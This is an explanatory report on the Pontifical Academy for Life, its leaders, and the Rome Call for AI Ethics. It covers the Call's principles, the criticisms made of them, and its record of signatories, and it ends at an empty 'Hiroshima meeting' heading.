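# The Pontifical Academy for Life and the Rome Call for AI Ethics

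## The Pontifical Academy for Life and the people who lead its work on AI

The Pontifical Academy for Life (the Academy) is the bioethics academy of the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church. Pope John Paul II founded it in 1994. Its main work on artificial intelligence (AI) is the Rome Call for AI Ethics (the Call), a short voluntary pledge on how to design and use AI. The Academy launched the Call on 28 February 2020 and signed it that day with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and Italy's innovation ministry. Other companies, universities and religious leaders have signed since.

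The Pontifical Academy for Life, the body behind the Rome Call, is a small papal institution. It has direct access to the pope but no power over the organisations that sign the Call.

### What the Academy can and cannot do

The *Statuto della Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Holy See Press Office, 2026) sets out the Academy's current constitution. Pope Leo XIV signed the statute on 27 February 2026, and it took effect immediately. Under it, the Academy's purpose is to defend and promote the value of human life and the dignity of the person. The Academy is to do this by studying problems that bear on human life, training people in a "culture of life", and informing Church leaders, medical institutions, the media and the public of what the studies find. Article 1 describes the work as mainly scientific.

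The statute gives the Academy no power to define doctrine, make Church law or supervise an outside organisation. The Academy's training activities must respect the Magisterium, the Church's teaching authority, and the statute provides for an Ecclesiastical Counsellor to check its pronouncements against Catholic teaching. That post stays vacant whenever the president or the chancellor is a cleric. Both are clerics now, so the leadership presumably does the checking itself.

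The pope appoints the president, who represents the Academy, directs its activities and answers to the pope for them. The pope also appoints the chancellor, who helps to run the Academy and can represent it in the president's name. Both sit on a governing council with six counsellors, four of them drawn from the ordinary members. The council meets at least twice a year to set the general direction of the work. The academicians do the scholarly work. They attend a yearly general assembly, present papers, discuss, vote, and propose subjects for study. The pope names up to seventy ordinary members for five years at a time, and the Academy also has honorary and corresponding members and researchers under 35. Religion News Service's *Pope Leo XIV wants to prioritize AI*, a report on the 2025 change of president, put the total at 159.

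So an initiative like the Call is largely up to the president. The statute does not require the academicians to vote before the president signs an agreement with a company. It has no category for signatories of a pledge, but it has a new one for "supporters", who share the Academy's aims and help it carry out its activities. The council appoints them for three years, once the Secretariat of State, the pope's central office, has cleared them. Aleteia (2026), a Catholic news site, described them as a kind of privileged partner and judged Leo's other changes marginal. Signing the Call does not make a company or any other organisation a supporter.

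The statute does not mention AI either. The Academy's mandate to deal with it rests on broad wording that Leo carried over unchanged from Francis (2016), in *Statuto della Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*. Francis kept the founding purpose and widened the field of study to include dignity at every age of life, respect between the sexes and between generations, and a "human ecology" that would restore the balance between people and the rest of creation. A technology that affects how people work, receive care or deal with one another fits easily under those headings. But neither statute names computer science among the disciplines from which academicians come (medicine, biology, theology, philosophy, anthropology, law, sociology, "etc.").

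### From bioethics to algorithms

John Paul II wanted the Academy's help in responding to a wave of abortion-rights legislation, especially in the West. Under Vincenzo Paglia, the Italian archbishop whom Francis made president in 2016, it turned to a wider set of subjects, including AI and biotechnology. Renzo Pegoraro, then chancellor and now president, told Religion News Service that the change came from Francis's idea of "global bioethics", in which the study of life and health has to include the environmental, economic and social conditions in which people live. Pegoraro said that abortion and euthanasia remained challenges for the Church, "but there are also others".

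The Academy's work on medicine led more directly to AI, because it already studied how medical technology affects patients and software was a fairly short step from there. In Catholic News Service's *CNS interviews the new president of the Pontifical Academy for Life*, from July 2025, Pegoraro listed digital medicine and health-care technology among the Academy's recent subjects of study, along with stem cells, neonatal screening and organ transplants.

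Official accounts of how the Call came about are brief. The Holy See Press Office's *Cisco signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2024) credits the Academy with conceiving and promoting the document, but it does not name the drafters or describe the first contacts with Microsoft and IBM. Readers therefore cannot tell from it whether the first corporate signatories helped to word the pledge. If they did, their signatures show less than if they had accepted terms written by someone else.

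The first signing closed a congress in Rome entitled "RenAIssance. For a Human-centric Artificial Intelligence". *Speeches*, a page on the Call's website, contains statements from those who took part. In the most informative of these, Paglia described the Call as the start of a movement that public institutions, charities and industry would join, and as a first attempt at a common ethical language. He also said that endorsing it involves signatories in considerable "costs and industrial commitment" in how they develop and distribute products, but he gave no figure and named no product.

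Francis set up the RenAIssance Foundation on 12 April 2021 to continue this work. It is a non-profit based at the Academy. Church law treats it as a separate legal person, though the Holy See Press Office calls it the Academy's "instrumental entity", meaning that it serves the Academy's purposes. It supports ethical reflection on new technologies and promotes the Call through work with governments, international bodies, universities and companies. The Academy and the foundation share many of the same people. Paglia presided over both in 2024. Andrea Ciucci, a priest from Milan, was the foundation's secretary general in March 2026 and became the Academy's chancellor on 10 April, according to GCatholic's *Pontifical Academy for Life*, a directory of Church offices. A company that deals with the foundation is therefore in practice dealing with the Academy, and the foundation is not an independent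 monitor of what the Academy promotes.

### Paglia, Pegoraro and Benanti

Paglia led the Academy from August 2016 until the spring of 2025, when he turned 80, five years past the usual retirement age for Vatican officials. In the AI work he was mostly a recruiter, seeking signatures from large technology companies and support from other religions. By April 2024, Jewish and Muslim representatives had signed as well as Christians. When the network-equipment company Cisco joined that month, he welcomed it as a supplier of the infrastructure and security on which other firms' AI depends, and spoke of combining its existing commitments with the principles of the Call. This is a softer description than the one he gave in 2020. A firm that adds principles to what it already does may not have to give up much, and Paglia did not say what Cisco would have to change.

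Pegoraro comes from medicine. A native of Padua, he took a medical degree there in 1985, became a priest in 1989 and later earned an advanced degree in bioethics. He taught nursing ethics at the Bambino Gesù, the Vatican's children's hospital in Rome, and from 2010 to 2013 was president of the European Association of Centres for Medical Ethics. Benedict XVI made him chancellor of the Academy in 2011, so he had served there for fourteen years, through the whole of the turn to AI, before Leo XIV promoted him. Spirit FM's *Leader of Pontifical Academy for Life offers overview of academy*, which carries an interview he gave to the Catholic broadcaster EWTN, dates the appointment to 27 May 2025. (GCatholic counts his presidency from 13 May.)

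In March 2026 Leo also named Pegoraro a bishop. Pegoraro now has the rank of archbishop and the titular see of Gabi, a diocese that exists only in name. In a letter dated 25 March acknowledging the news (Pontifical Academy for Life, 2026), he wrote about care for people wounded "in body and soul" and about war and unjust inequality, but did not mention technology.

His stated concerns about AI are more specific than Paglia's. He told Catholic News Service that the most pressing issue is who manages data, how they store it, and what the largest technology companies want it for. He said those companies' wealth is the data that people themselves put on the internet. He thought the work of the European Union and the United Nations on this was not enough, and called for a worldwide public debate followed by "a grand coalition" to protect data. He also planned to extend the Call into medicine through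 a conference in Rome in November 2025, which the Academy organised with an international federation of Catholic doctors. He supported using robots in the care of old and disabled people, provided that the patient's needs come first. He told Religion News Service that the Call initiative opposes military use of AI.

These concerns are in some tension with the Academy's method. Several of the companies with the most data are the kind whose signatures the Academy seeks, and Microsoft, which the news service's editors listed among the firms Pegoraro meant, was one of the first signatories. He would probably answer that a coalition has to include them. He told the news service that the Academy wants to work with everyone who is truly interested in the common good, "believers and nonbelievers alike".

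His best-known remark on AI came on 25 May 2026, when he opened a conference at the Lateran Palace in Rome that the Academy had organised with the Mediterranean branch of the consultancy Deloitte. He said AI can be a precious aid but "cannot decide on its own what is right, what is human". Rome Call for AI Ethics' *AI cannot decide on its own what is right and human* (2026) quotes his next sentence, in which he said this responsibility "remains ours". This shows that he was talking about who must answer for a decision, and he did not predict what AI systems will be able to do. He wanted people to ask who is guiding the development of AI, by what criteria, and with what effect on the most vulnerable. Those are good questions for a signatory, though he did not put them to any company by name.

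Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar, supplies most of the technical vocabulary. He coined the term "algor-ethics" for building ethical principles into algorithms from the start, and the Call adopted it. In April 2024 the Holy See Press Office listed him as professor of the ethics of technologies at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome, scientific director of the RenAIssance Foundation, and a member of the UN's advisory body on AI, which he joined in 2023. The Rome Call site still described him as the foundation's scientific director when it announced his part in a UNESCO discussion of AI agents in September 2026.

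Of the three, Benanti talks most like someone from the industry. At the Cisco signing he treated ethics largely as a matter of enabling AI properly, which meant large, good-quality, unbiased training data sets, access to computing infrastructure, people with the right skills, rules for governing development, and transparent and accountable systems. A company would also want much of this for commercial reasons, which may help explain why technology firms find him easy to work with. He gave outsiders no test for whether a firm meets these conditions. The paragraph under his name on the Call's page of speeches is not safe evidence of his views, because it is identical to the one under the name of David Sassoli, then president of the European Parliament.

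### The dispute over the Academy under Francis

When companies met the Academy in 2020, it was in the middle of a quarrel within the Church. Its first president, the French geneticist Jérôme Lejeune, had required members to sign a declaration that every human being is a person and that the same human being exists from the embryo until death. Catholic News Agency reported that Francis's 2016 statute dropped this requirement. Members instead promise to defend the value of life and the dignity of the person in line with the Magisterium, and they can lose their title if they publicly and deliberately act against those principles. The Academy now has Jewish, Muslim and Greek Orthodox members. Pegoraro told EWTN that they agree with Catholic teaching on human life.

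Conservative critics did not think the new undertaking was an adequate substitute for the old one. They objected to members who had supported abortion rights, and to remarks by Paglia that they took as favouring a bill on assisted suicide in Italy. Some also saw the reform as a break with John Paul II's legacy, which Francis always disputed, according to Aleteia. The Vatican defended one contested appointment as a contribution to dialogue. Pegoraro replied in 2025 that criticism is "unavoidable" on such delicate subjects and that the Academy follows the path the popes have laid down. His promotion suggests that Leo agrees, but the argument has continued. The Catholic Herald's *Vatican academy member who backed abortion speaks at Rome plenary* (2026) reported on a speech to the February 2026 assembly by the economist Mariana Mazzucato, who was appointed in 2022 after expressing support for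 abortion rights.

The reported objections concern abortion, euthanasia, contraception and who may be a member of the Academy. A Religion News Service article covered both the quarrel and the Call, and reported no complaint against the Call. However, the Academy took up AI, among other subjects, as it gave less attention to abortion, so a critic of that shift has a reason to see the AI work as a distraction. The practical risk to a signatory looks small, because the undertaking on human life binds academicians, not companies that sign the Call. A secular company might still want to know that Catholics differ in their regard for the Academy, particularly if it hopes that signing will earn their goodwill.

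### One Vatican voice among several

When the Academy launched the Call, it was the most visible Vatican body working on AI, but other Vatican bodies now work on AI too. Two departments of the Holy See, those for doctrine and for culture and education, issued *Antiqua et nova*, a document on AI that Pegoraro recommended in 2025 for its criteria of judgement. On 16 May 2026, the Holy See published Leo's decision to set up an Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which works across its departments.

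The Academy has one of the seven seats on the commission. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Pope Leo XIV* (2026) lists the other six members: that dicastery (a department of the Holy See); the departments for doctrine, for culture and education, and for communication; and the pontifical academies of sciences and of social sciences. Three other offices, including the Secretariat of State, attend as observers. The development dicastery coordinates the commission for the first year and has given that job to its former head, Cardinal Michael Czerny.

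The commission's work is mostly internal. Its members exchange information about their projects, discuss policies for the use of AI within the Holy See, keep in touch with experts and help local churches. The dicastery's description of the commission doesn't mention the Call, or any role in gathering signatures or checking on signatories. The Call therefore remains the Academy's initiative for now, but a company can no longer assume that the Academy's view of AI represents the whole Vatican's.

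The pope's own teaching ranks above all these bodies. On 25 May 2026 Leo published *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical (a pope's formal teaching letter), on protecting the human person in the time of AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026) compared the step with what Francis had done for climate change a decade earlier, and pictured Leo at the presentation with Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. The encyclical warns that technology "detached from ethics and responsibility" will make decisions about life and death faster and more impersonal, and will make force seem a workable option. An encyclical carries an authority that nothing from the Academy can have, because it belongs to the Magisterium, which the Academy's statute obliges it to respect.

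At the Lateran conference, on the day the encyclical came out, Pegoraro cited Leo's letter and then said that the Call "finds very strong confirmation today". The account of his speech on the Call's website includes no passage in which Leo names the Call. The confirmation Pegoraro described lies in shared themes: human dignity, the common good, and the idea that technology is never neutral once it enters work and care. A signatory can fairly say that the Call and the encyclical share those concerns, but would need to cite a specific passage to say that the encyclical endorses the Call.

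## What the Rome Call asks of those who sign

The Rome Call is a few pages of prose followed by six principles of a line or two each. The prose has an introduction and three parts, on ethics, education and rights. The official English text, the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020), has no definitions section, no timetable and no clause on what happens if a signatory breaks a principle.

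Despite the Academy's role in the Call, the text "is not an official document" of the Academy. Cory Andrew Labrecque, a theologian and Academy member who attended the launch, explained this in *The Rome Call for AI Ethics*, written for AI and Faith, an organisation that brings religious thinkers into debates on AI. Church leaders led the work, AI experts (including some members of the Academy) contributed, and the text later went to the Holy See's Secretary of State for approval. Signing it therefore does not mean subscribing to Catholic doctrine. The text cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights three times and never mentions God.

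### From the introduction to facial recognition

The Rome Call starts from the view that AI changes how people perceive reality and themselves, as well as how they carry out tasks, and that its benefits are not guaranteed. It calls for technology that serves the whole "human family", with attention to the most vulnerable and to the natural environment, and that supports people without gradually replacing them. For a signatory, the most important part of the introduction is probably the commitment to accept responsibilities "from design through to distribution and use", because a company that accepts this can't easily deny responsibility for what its customers do with a product.

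The part on ethics requires progress to include everyone, aim at the good of humankind and of each person, and care for the planet. More specifically, it requires that people know when they are interacting with a machine, and it forbids using AI to exploit people, especially vulnerable ones. A chatbot operator could quickly check its own product against the first of these two rules. Both are among the firmest demands in the document, but neither is one of its six principles.

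The section on education mostly concerns schools, universities and governments. The Rome Call asks for curricula that combine the humanities, science and technology; lifelong learning for older people; and AI that helps disabled people study and work. It is hard to say what a software company should do about this beyond training its staff and supporting teaching. The line about giving older people access to offline services during the digital transition is relevant to any bank or public agency that plans to replace a counter with an app.

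The Rome Call's section on rights includes a "duty of explanation", which covers both the criteria an algorithm uses to decide and the purpose it serves. If a bank's software refuses someone a loan, the criteria would be the factors that counted against the applicant, such as income or past defaults. The purpose would be what the bank set the software to achieve, and the applicant could reasonably want to know whether that was, say, fewer defaults or more profit per customer. The Rome Call first says it is essential only "to consider some form of" this duty. It then states that such systems must be able to give individuals information on the logic behind decisions, and a signatory would be wise to plan for this firmer requirement.

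The same part calls for new regulation of technologies that carry a higher risk to human rights, such as facial recognition. It lists no other high-risk uses and does not propose a ban or a pause. Even so, the request applies to a company's political activity as well as its products. A signatory that lobbied against transparency rules for facial recognition would have trouble reconciling that with the text.

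### The six principles in two wordings

The principles now exist in a longer version from 2020 and a shorter one on *The call*, the page of the Rome Call's website that sets out the pledge.

| Principle | 2020 text | Website |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | "in principle, AI systems must be explainable" | Systems must be "understandable to all" |
| Inclusion | Consider the needs of all, so that everyone can benefit and develop | Systems must not discriminate against anyone |
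| Responsibility (website: Accountability) | Those who design and deploy AI must act "with responsibility and transparency" | Someone must always take responsibility for what a machine does |
| Impartiality | Do not create bias or act on it | Systems must not follow or create biases |
| Reliability | Systems "must be able to work reliably" | AI "must be reliable" |
| Security and privacy | Work securely and respect users' privacy | The same in substance |

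The change to transparency matters most for a developer. "In principle" can mean "as a rule" or "in theory, if not always in practice". Pegoraro and Curzel (2023), in *Rome call for AI Ethics*, took the stricter reading, writing "as a matter of principle". (Elisabetta Curzel worked in the RenAIssance Foundation's press office.) Under the 2020 wording, an explanation that a specialist can follow might be enough. "Understandable to all" also includes patients, job applicants and children. Nobody can yet give the general public a full account of how a large neural network reached a particular answer. But a developer can explain in plain language what the system is for, what data went into it and where it tends to fail, and the principle is workable only if that is enough.

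The website's inclusion principle is narrower and firmer than the 2020 wording because it forbids discrimination rather than asking developers to consider everyone's needs. Under the 2020 wording, a developer would have to find out whether a product works for disabled users, speakers of smaller languages and people with old phones. A voice assistant that works only in English neglects the needs of most of the world, but it is arguable whether it discriminates against anyone.

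The third principle has changed in content as well as name. The 2020 version described how to work, while the newer wording requires someone to answer for the result. A developer would therefore have to give each system an owner and settle by contract whether the supplier or the customer answers for any harm the system does.

The third principle's new name, "Accountability", seems less settled than its new content. The Pontifical Academy for Life's brochure *Rome Call for AI Ethic* prints both versions and calls the principle "Responsibility" in each. The brochure gives the RenAIssance Foundation's address, so it probably dates from 2021 or later. Pegoraro and Curzel used "Accountability", but with the older content. As late as June 2026, Religions for Peace's *Forging Paths for Shared Sacred Flourishing* (2026), a paper for a meeting of the interfaith body's council, used "Responsibility".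 Translation may explain some of this variation, since the Italian *responsabilità* can mean either.

The definition of reliability is close to circular in both versions. The Religions for Peace paper improves on this by specifying "consistent, accurate, and trustworthy results", which at least gives a developer something to measure. In practice, the principle would mean setting an acceptable error rate for a stated use and testing against it before release and continuing after.

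Security and privacy require a developer to protect a system from attack and to handle personal data properly. Pegoraro and Curzel show that a system can perform well even when its developer mishandles personal data. Their example is DeepMind Health, a Google-owned business whose software gave correct indications from eye scans in 94% of cases, but which acquired the sensitive data of 1.6 million patients without telling them beforehand. They also doubt that the European right to have personal data erased can easily work with AI.

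### Impartiality in a hiring tool

An invented example shows how much the impartiality principle leaves open. A company uses an AI tool to shortlist job applicants. Two groups of 500 people apply. In group A, 300 are qualified, and in group B, 200 are. The tool shortlists all the qualified people and nobody else.

By one measure the tool is perfectly fair. It makes no errors, so qualified people have a 100% chance of selection in either group, and unqualified people have a 0% chance. But it selects 60% of group A and 40% of group B, a ratio of 0.67 (40/60). It therefore fails the four-fifths test, a rule of thumb from US employment regulation that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination.

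The company could make the tool pass by shortlisting 40 unqualified people from group B, which would raise that group's rate to 48%, or by rejecting 50 qualified people from group A, which would lower that group's rate to 50%. Either change would bring the ratio to exactly 0.8, but the tool would then treat equally qualified people differently according to their group. If the groups differ in their share of qualified people, no tool can select from both at equal rates without making errors.

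The principle does not settle which measure counts. "Do not create or act according to bias" seems to favour the error-free tool. The website's ban on systems that "follow" biases might count against that tool if group B has fewer qualified people because of worse schooling, or because the company's idea of "qualified" is skewed. Two signatories could adopt opposite policies and both claim to comply, so an employer that signs should state which measure it uses and why.

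### From a wish to a commitment

In the sentence that introduces the principles, the 2020 sponsors "express their desire to work together" to promote algor-ethics, which the text defines as the ethical use of AI according to the six principles. Rome Call's launch-day press release, *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome*, quotes the same sentence. Strictly read, it expresses only a wish to cooperate in promoting algor-ethics, which is less than a casual reader might assume. The website goes further, saying that signatories "commit to follow and comply with" the principles. Pegoraro and Curzel had already described signing as a commitment to the principles in 2023.

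According to the website and the brochure, signatories also committed "to request" AI that does not have greater profit or the gradual replacement of workers as its "sole goal". This promise is not in the 2020 text. "Request" is an odd verb for companies that build AI themselves. The word "sole" also makes the promise lenient, since a firm that automates jobs can nearly always point to another goal.

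New signatories must also meet conditions listed on a separate page, the Rome Call's *Join Us*. An organisation must make "concrete commitments" to apply the principles, promote them in its field and to possible new signatories, report on what it does, and publicise the Call. It should not have policies incompatible with the principles. In return, it is listed on the website and joins a network. The reporting condition could be the most useful, but the page does not specify who receives the reports, how often, or what they should contain.

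An organisation about to sign should ask the Academy in writing which text the signature covers, and should assume that outsiders will hold it to the stricter version. The engineers and lawyers who would be responsible for meeting the requirement to "comply" should see the text before the communications department announces the signing. It would be fair to judge the first signatories by the 2020 sentence, unless they have since accepted the later wording.

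### What Benanti means by algor-ethics

Benanti was using the term "algor-ethics" by May 2018. In *Algor-Ethics*, a TEDxRoma talk he gave that month, he proposed a "universal language" that would make moral value understandable to a machine (Benanti, 2018). Pegoraro and Curzel trace the term to a book he published the same year, whose title pairs it with "algocracy", or rule by algorithms.

He explained the idea more fully to the Italian Catholic news agency SIR in *Artificial intelligence. Paolo Benanti*. He argued that machines decide using numerical values, so an ethical value can affect a decision only if it is in a form the machine can process. Algor-ethics would supply "tables of values, principles and norms" in machine language. The one mechanism he described was a kind of uncertainty that designers would build into the machine, which would prompt a human to validate the decision when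 the machine was in doubt.

To take another invented case, suppose that software gives every X-ray a probability of disease. Its designers might let it clear scans below 2%, mark those above 90% as urgent and send the rest to a radiologist. They make the ethical choice when they set those two numbers. If the probabilities are accurate, designers who choose a 2% cut-off accept that up to one in fifty cleared patients may be ill. With a lower cut-off, the software would miss fewer sick patients but take up more of the radiologist's time.

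A rule built into the software applies to every X-ray it reads, whereas engineers may forget a code of conduct or leave the company. This is the appeal of "ethics by design", the Call's phrase for dealing with ethics from the beginning of an algorithm's development. But somebody still has to choose the numbers in the rule, and the software won't refer a case to a human if it gives a wrong answer a high confidence score. Benanti also told SIR that outside bodies should certify these machines, and he questioned whether algorithms should stay "black boxes" under copyright protection. The Call includes a demand for transparency but none for certification.

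Other people have since used the word more loosely. The programme notes for ThinkND's *Soc(AI)ety Seminars, Part 4*, a University of Notre Dame seminar with Benanti, use it as the name of a field of study. Francis (2023), in *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the "Rome Call" Meeting*, defined it as "ethical reflection on the use of algorithms", though he wanted that reflection to extend to technical development. Pegoraro and Curzel wrote that it should give direction rather than act as a restraint.

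Yet Francis said in the same address that it was not acceptable to entrust a decision about an asylum seeker's life and future to an algorithm. The six principles don't clearly rule this out. An asylum system that was accurate, unbiased and explainable, with a named official answerable for it, could arguably satisfy all of them. A company that sells software to border agencies should find out whether the Academy reads the Call as Francis did.

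### The Hiroshima addendum on generative AI

The 2020 text is mainly about systems that make decisions about people. It offers little guidance on generative AI, which produces text, images, sound and video, though an addendum from July 2024 adds some. Holy See Press Office (2024) reported that Benanti presented the addendum at an interfaith meeting in Hiroshima. The advance notice, *AI Ethics for Peace* (Holy See Press Office, 2024), stated that it would become "an integral part" of the Call.

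The addendum keeps the six headings but changes what several of them require. In the text reproduced in Religions for Peace Japan's *Hiroshima Addendum*, transparency means that machine-made content, however lifelike, must be immediately recognisable to every user. Accountability calls for standards to certify where digital content comes from and a reliable way to trace its history. Inclusion now covers cultures, traditions and languages. Under impartiality, generated content must avoid perpetuating or amplifying existing biases. The entries on reliability and on security and privacy add little beyond emphasis. The addendum closes by asking developers, suppliers and users to consider the technology's long-term environmental and social effects.

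The rule on recognisable content is probably the hardest to keep, although it is the easiest to test. A developer can put a visible label on a video, but the addendum also covers text, and plain text copied from a chat window usually carries no label. It is also unclear whom the addendum binds, because the website's page on the pledge lists the six principles without it, and organisations that signed before July 2024 signed a version that did not include it.

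### Objections to the text, and its defence

The most detailed criticism of the Call's wording is AI and Faith's *AI and Ethics*, by the research director of the organisation's think tank. The writer collected ethical statements on AI from more than 30 other organisations, sorted their contents into over 40 categories of principle, and checked the Call against them. The Call did not conflict with the other statements, but it was among the shorter and less explanatory ones. Its principles did not cover many of the categories, including liability, employment and governance.

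The writer then criticized the principles one by one. The term "explainable" needs a definition. The inclusion principle leaves "needs" and "best possible conditions" undefined, and the reliability principle defines reliability by repeating the word. The impartiality principle combines bias, fairness and dignity, which the writer thinks deserve separate treatment. The Call also sets out no consequences for signatories that violate it, whereas the European Commission's expert group had included a clause on redress for people harmed by AI.

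One person made this comparison, and it covers only texts, so it cannot show whether signatories behave better or worse than other companies. Counting missing categories also favours long documents over short ones. The points about undefined terms are stronger because any reader can check them against the text, and the hiring example supports them. The writer's complaint that the Call lacks the concept of accountability is partly out of date because the website now uses the word, but the new wording still includes no consequence for a breach.

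*Beyond Algorethics* (Machidon, 2025) raises a deeper doubt about whether principles for designers can be enough. Octavian Machidon, a computer scientist at the University of Ljubljana, examines recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos, posts or products a person sees next. His argument is conceptual and draws on other people's studies rather than a new experiment. He argues that recommender systems reduce a person to a profile of past behaviour and then look for whatever will hold that person's attention, which can mean exploiting a weakness. His evidence includes a 2023 Amnesty International investigation, which found that TikTok steered users interested in mental health towards distressing content. Designers know of remedies, such as more varied recommendations and more control for users, but Machidon thinks platforms are unlikely to adopt protections that conflict with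 a business built on engagement. He therefore calls design ethics necessary but inadequate, and proposes regulation, research and education alongside it.

The argument works well against the six principles taken alone. A video app could explain its recommendations, treat all groups alike, run without faults and protect its data, and still keep a fourteen-year-old watching until three in the morning. The whole Call is harder to criticize this way, because it also forbids exploiting vulnerable people and asks for both regulation and education. Several of Machidon's remedies are also design features, so much of the disagreement is about who should make companies adopt them. Some in the Vatican have similar doubts about codes. Antonio Staglianò, president of the Pontifical Academy of Theology, told reporters in May 2026 that ethical guidelines alone are "a cold code of regulations" and hard to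 enforce, according to Catholic News Service's *Pope will show an ethical code for AI is not enough*.

The Call's defenders can cite its introduction, which describes it as "a step forward" in the search for "a language and solutions we can share". AI and Faith's research director credits it with this. Paglia's launch statement on the Rome Call website likewise treats signing as a starting point. On this view, the vagueness is useful because Microsoft, a UN agency and a rabbi would probably not have signed the same detailed technical standard.

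That is a reasonable defence of the 2020 text, whose sponsors only expressed a desire to work together. It is much weaker for the website's version, because a promise to comply needs terms clear enough to tell when someone has broken them. Labrecque wrote after the launch that the task was now to elaborate the principles, especially for cases where they hinder innovation and productivity. The Hiroshima addendum does some of this for generative AI but does not cover what a company should do when a principle costs it money.

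## How signatures were gathered, from Microsoft to the Hiroshima meeting

Organisations join the Rome Call as signatories and private individuals as endorsers. Both can join through the "Join Us" page of the Call's website, according to the RenAIssance Foundation's *Mission Report*, which covers October 2022 to October 2023. Large companies and religious leaders have usually signed at a ceremony instead, most often in Rome and sometimes on the same day as an audience with the pope.

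### Vetting, fees and reports

On paper, the foundation sets selective conditions. On the Rome Call site, it invites organisations with the size, credibility and impact to give AI ethics a "decisive acceleration" in fields such as health, food safety and research. They should be able to lead the international debate, and their past actions should show that they want to invest in the subject. These conditions were still on the site in mid-November 2026.

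But the page lists no procedure for checking any of this, no reviewer and no evidence requirement. The first condition can't be strict either, because the supporters include the Ursuline Academy of Dallas, a Catholic girls' school that may do excellent work on AI but is unlikely to lead an international debate. Someone at the foundation presumably looks at each application before posting a name, but that is much less than examining the applicant's products, and a signature is not proof that anyone did so.

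The page mentions no fee. The Mission Report invites donations to the foundation as a separate way to support the Call. It contains no accounts or list of donors, so readers can't tell from it whether signatories also give money.

Signatories promise reports that need only cover "the initiatives undertaken", so a company could list its training courses and conference talks and leave out a product it withdrew because of bias.

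The RenAIssance Foundation's *Supporters* page lists only twenty endorsers, about half of them academics. One is Jimena Viveros, a member of the same UN advisory body on AI as Benanti. Another is Jeff Kavanaugh, who heads a research institute at the Indian technology company Infosys. His endorsement is personal and does not make Infosys a signatory.

### The record of signatures

The table lists the signings with known dates. It is incomplete because the foundation also counts other companies and universities among its supporters.

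| Date | Signatory | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2020 | The Academy | Vincenzo Paglia, president |
| | Microsoft | Brad Smith, president |
| | IBM | John Kelly III, executive vice president |
| | FAO | Qu Dongyu, director-general |
| | Italy's innovation ministry | Paola Pisano, minister |
| 27 October 2022 | Eight universities: Notre Dame and Florida (US), Navarra and Schiller International (Spain), SWPS (Poland), Catholic University of Croatia, Chuo (Japan), Johannesburg (South Africa) | University representatives |
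| 10 January 2023 | Jewish and Muslim leaders | Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz; Sheikh Al Mahfoudh Bin Bayyah, for Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah |
| 21 September 2023 | Latin American universities | Deans |
| 24 April 2024 | Cisco | Chuck Robbins, chair and chief executive |
| 30 April 2024 | Church of England | Justin Welby, Archbishop of Canterbury |
| 10 July 2024 | Leaders of world religions, at Hiroshima | Sixteen new signatories |
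| 13 June 2025 | Qualcomm | Cristiano Amon, president and chief executive |
| 27 October 2025 | Salesforce | Sabastian Niles, president and chief legal officer |
| October 2025 to January 2026 (dates of website posts) | GEDAI, Ursuline Academy of Dallas, Arrupe Virtual Learning Institute, Imam Mahdi Association of Marjaeya, Roya Institute for Global Justice | Not stated |

The RenAIssance Foundation's *The First Signatories* gives the names and offices of the first five. Pope Francis was not among them. Paglia read out a speech the pope had prepared, according to the Rome Call launch release. David Sassoli, the president of the European Parliament, spoke but did not sign, so the Parliament is not a signatory. In his statement for the release, Smith called the Call a step towards a "thoughtful, respectful, and inclusive conversation" about technology and humanity. Kelly said that people would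 trust AI more when they saw companies dealing directly with questions of trust. Neither named anything his company would do differently.

Italy's signature has held up least well. The Academy marked the first anniversary in February 2021 with Microsoft, IBM and FAO. The RenAIssance Foundation's *Building momentum on the ethical approach towards Artificial Intelligence* (2021) mentions the Italian minister's signature but includes no new statement from Italy. In 2024 the Holy See Press Office attributed the signature to the innovation ministry of "the then Italian government". A company's pledge normally outlasts the executive who signed it, but a minister's may not survive a change of government unless the next minister takes it up.

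Paglia said at that anniversary that the "family" of signatories had grown and that he had opened a channel to the other monotheistic religions. But the next large group to sign was eight universities, at a summit for universities that IBM, the Academy and the University of Notre Dame in Indiana organised on 26 and 27 October 2022. IBM, which had already signed, was helping to recruit others, as signatories are asked to do under the Call's conditions.

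Attendance counts differ. The foundation's Mission Report counts more than 130 people from 40 institutions, 28 of them universities. *Looking Back at the Rome Call for AI Ethics*, by the host, the Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab, counts 36 universities, while IBM (2024) counts 40 educational institutions. The University of Notre Dame's *Notre Dame to sign Rome Call for AI Ethics* announced that the summit would be both in person and online, so some counts may include remote participants while others don't. By either count of universities, at least twenty attended without signing. This doesn't show that they refused, because the lab describes signing as an "additional purpose" for which only the eight signatories had come. Participants discussed a shared catalogue of courses and a joint approach to accrediting bodies, to get AI ethics into required curricula.

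Much less is known about the Latin American signing. The Mission Report covers it in a photograph caption, which states that deans of public and private universities signed when they met Francis. The caption doesn't name the universities, give a number, or specify whether the deans were committing their institutions or only themselves.

### Religious leaders join

The signing of 10 January 2023 took place in Vatican City. The RenAIssance Foundation's *The Abrahamic commitment to the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2023) lists the promoters as the foundation, the Chief Rabbinate of Israel's commission for interfaith relations, and the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, an Emirati body that works on relations between religions. Paglia signed again, beside Weisz, a member of the Chief Rabbinate's council, and Bin Bayyah, who signed on behalf of the Forum's head. The Forum's head also chairs the United Arab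 Emirates' council for religious rulings.

Microsoft, IBM and FAO sent senior people. According to FAO's *AI Ethics*, the organisers had a joint declaration by the three religions read aloud after talks by academics and a former Spanish foreign minister. Francis received the participants and told them he was glad they wanted to involve the other great religions too, an aim that led to the Hiroshima meeting.

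Two more signatures came first. Robbins signed for Cisco in Rome and met Francis privately, as ABC News' *Cisco Systems joins Microsoft, IBM in Vatican pledge* reported. Six days later, Welby signed at the Academy's headquarters, saying that advances in AI "cannot be the sole property of its developers". Welby led the worldwide Anglican Communion but signed only for the Church of England, according to Vatican News' *Archbishop of Canterbury Justin Welby endorses Rome Call for AI ethics*.

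### The Hiroshima meeting

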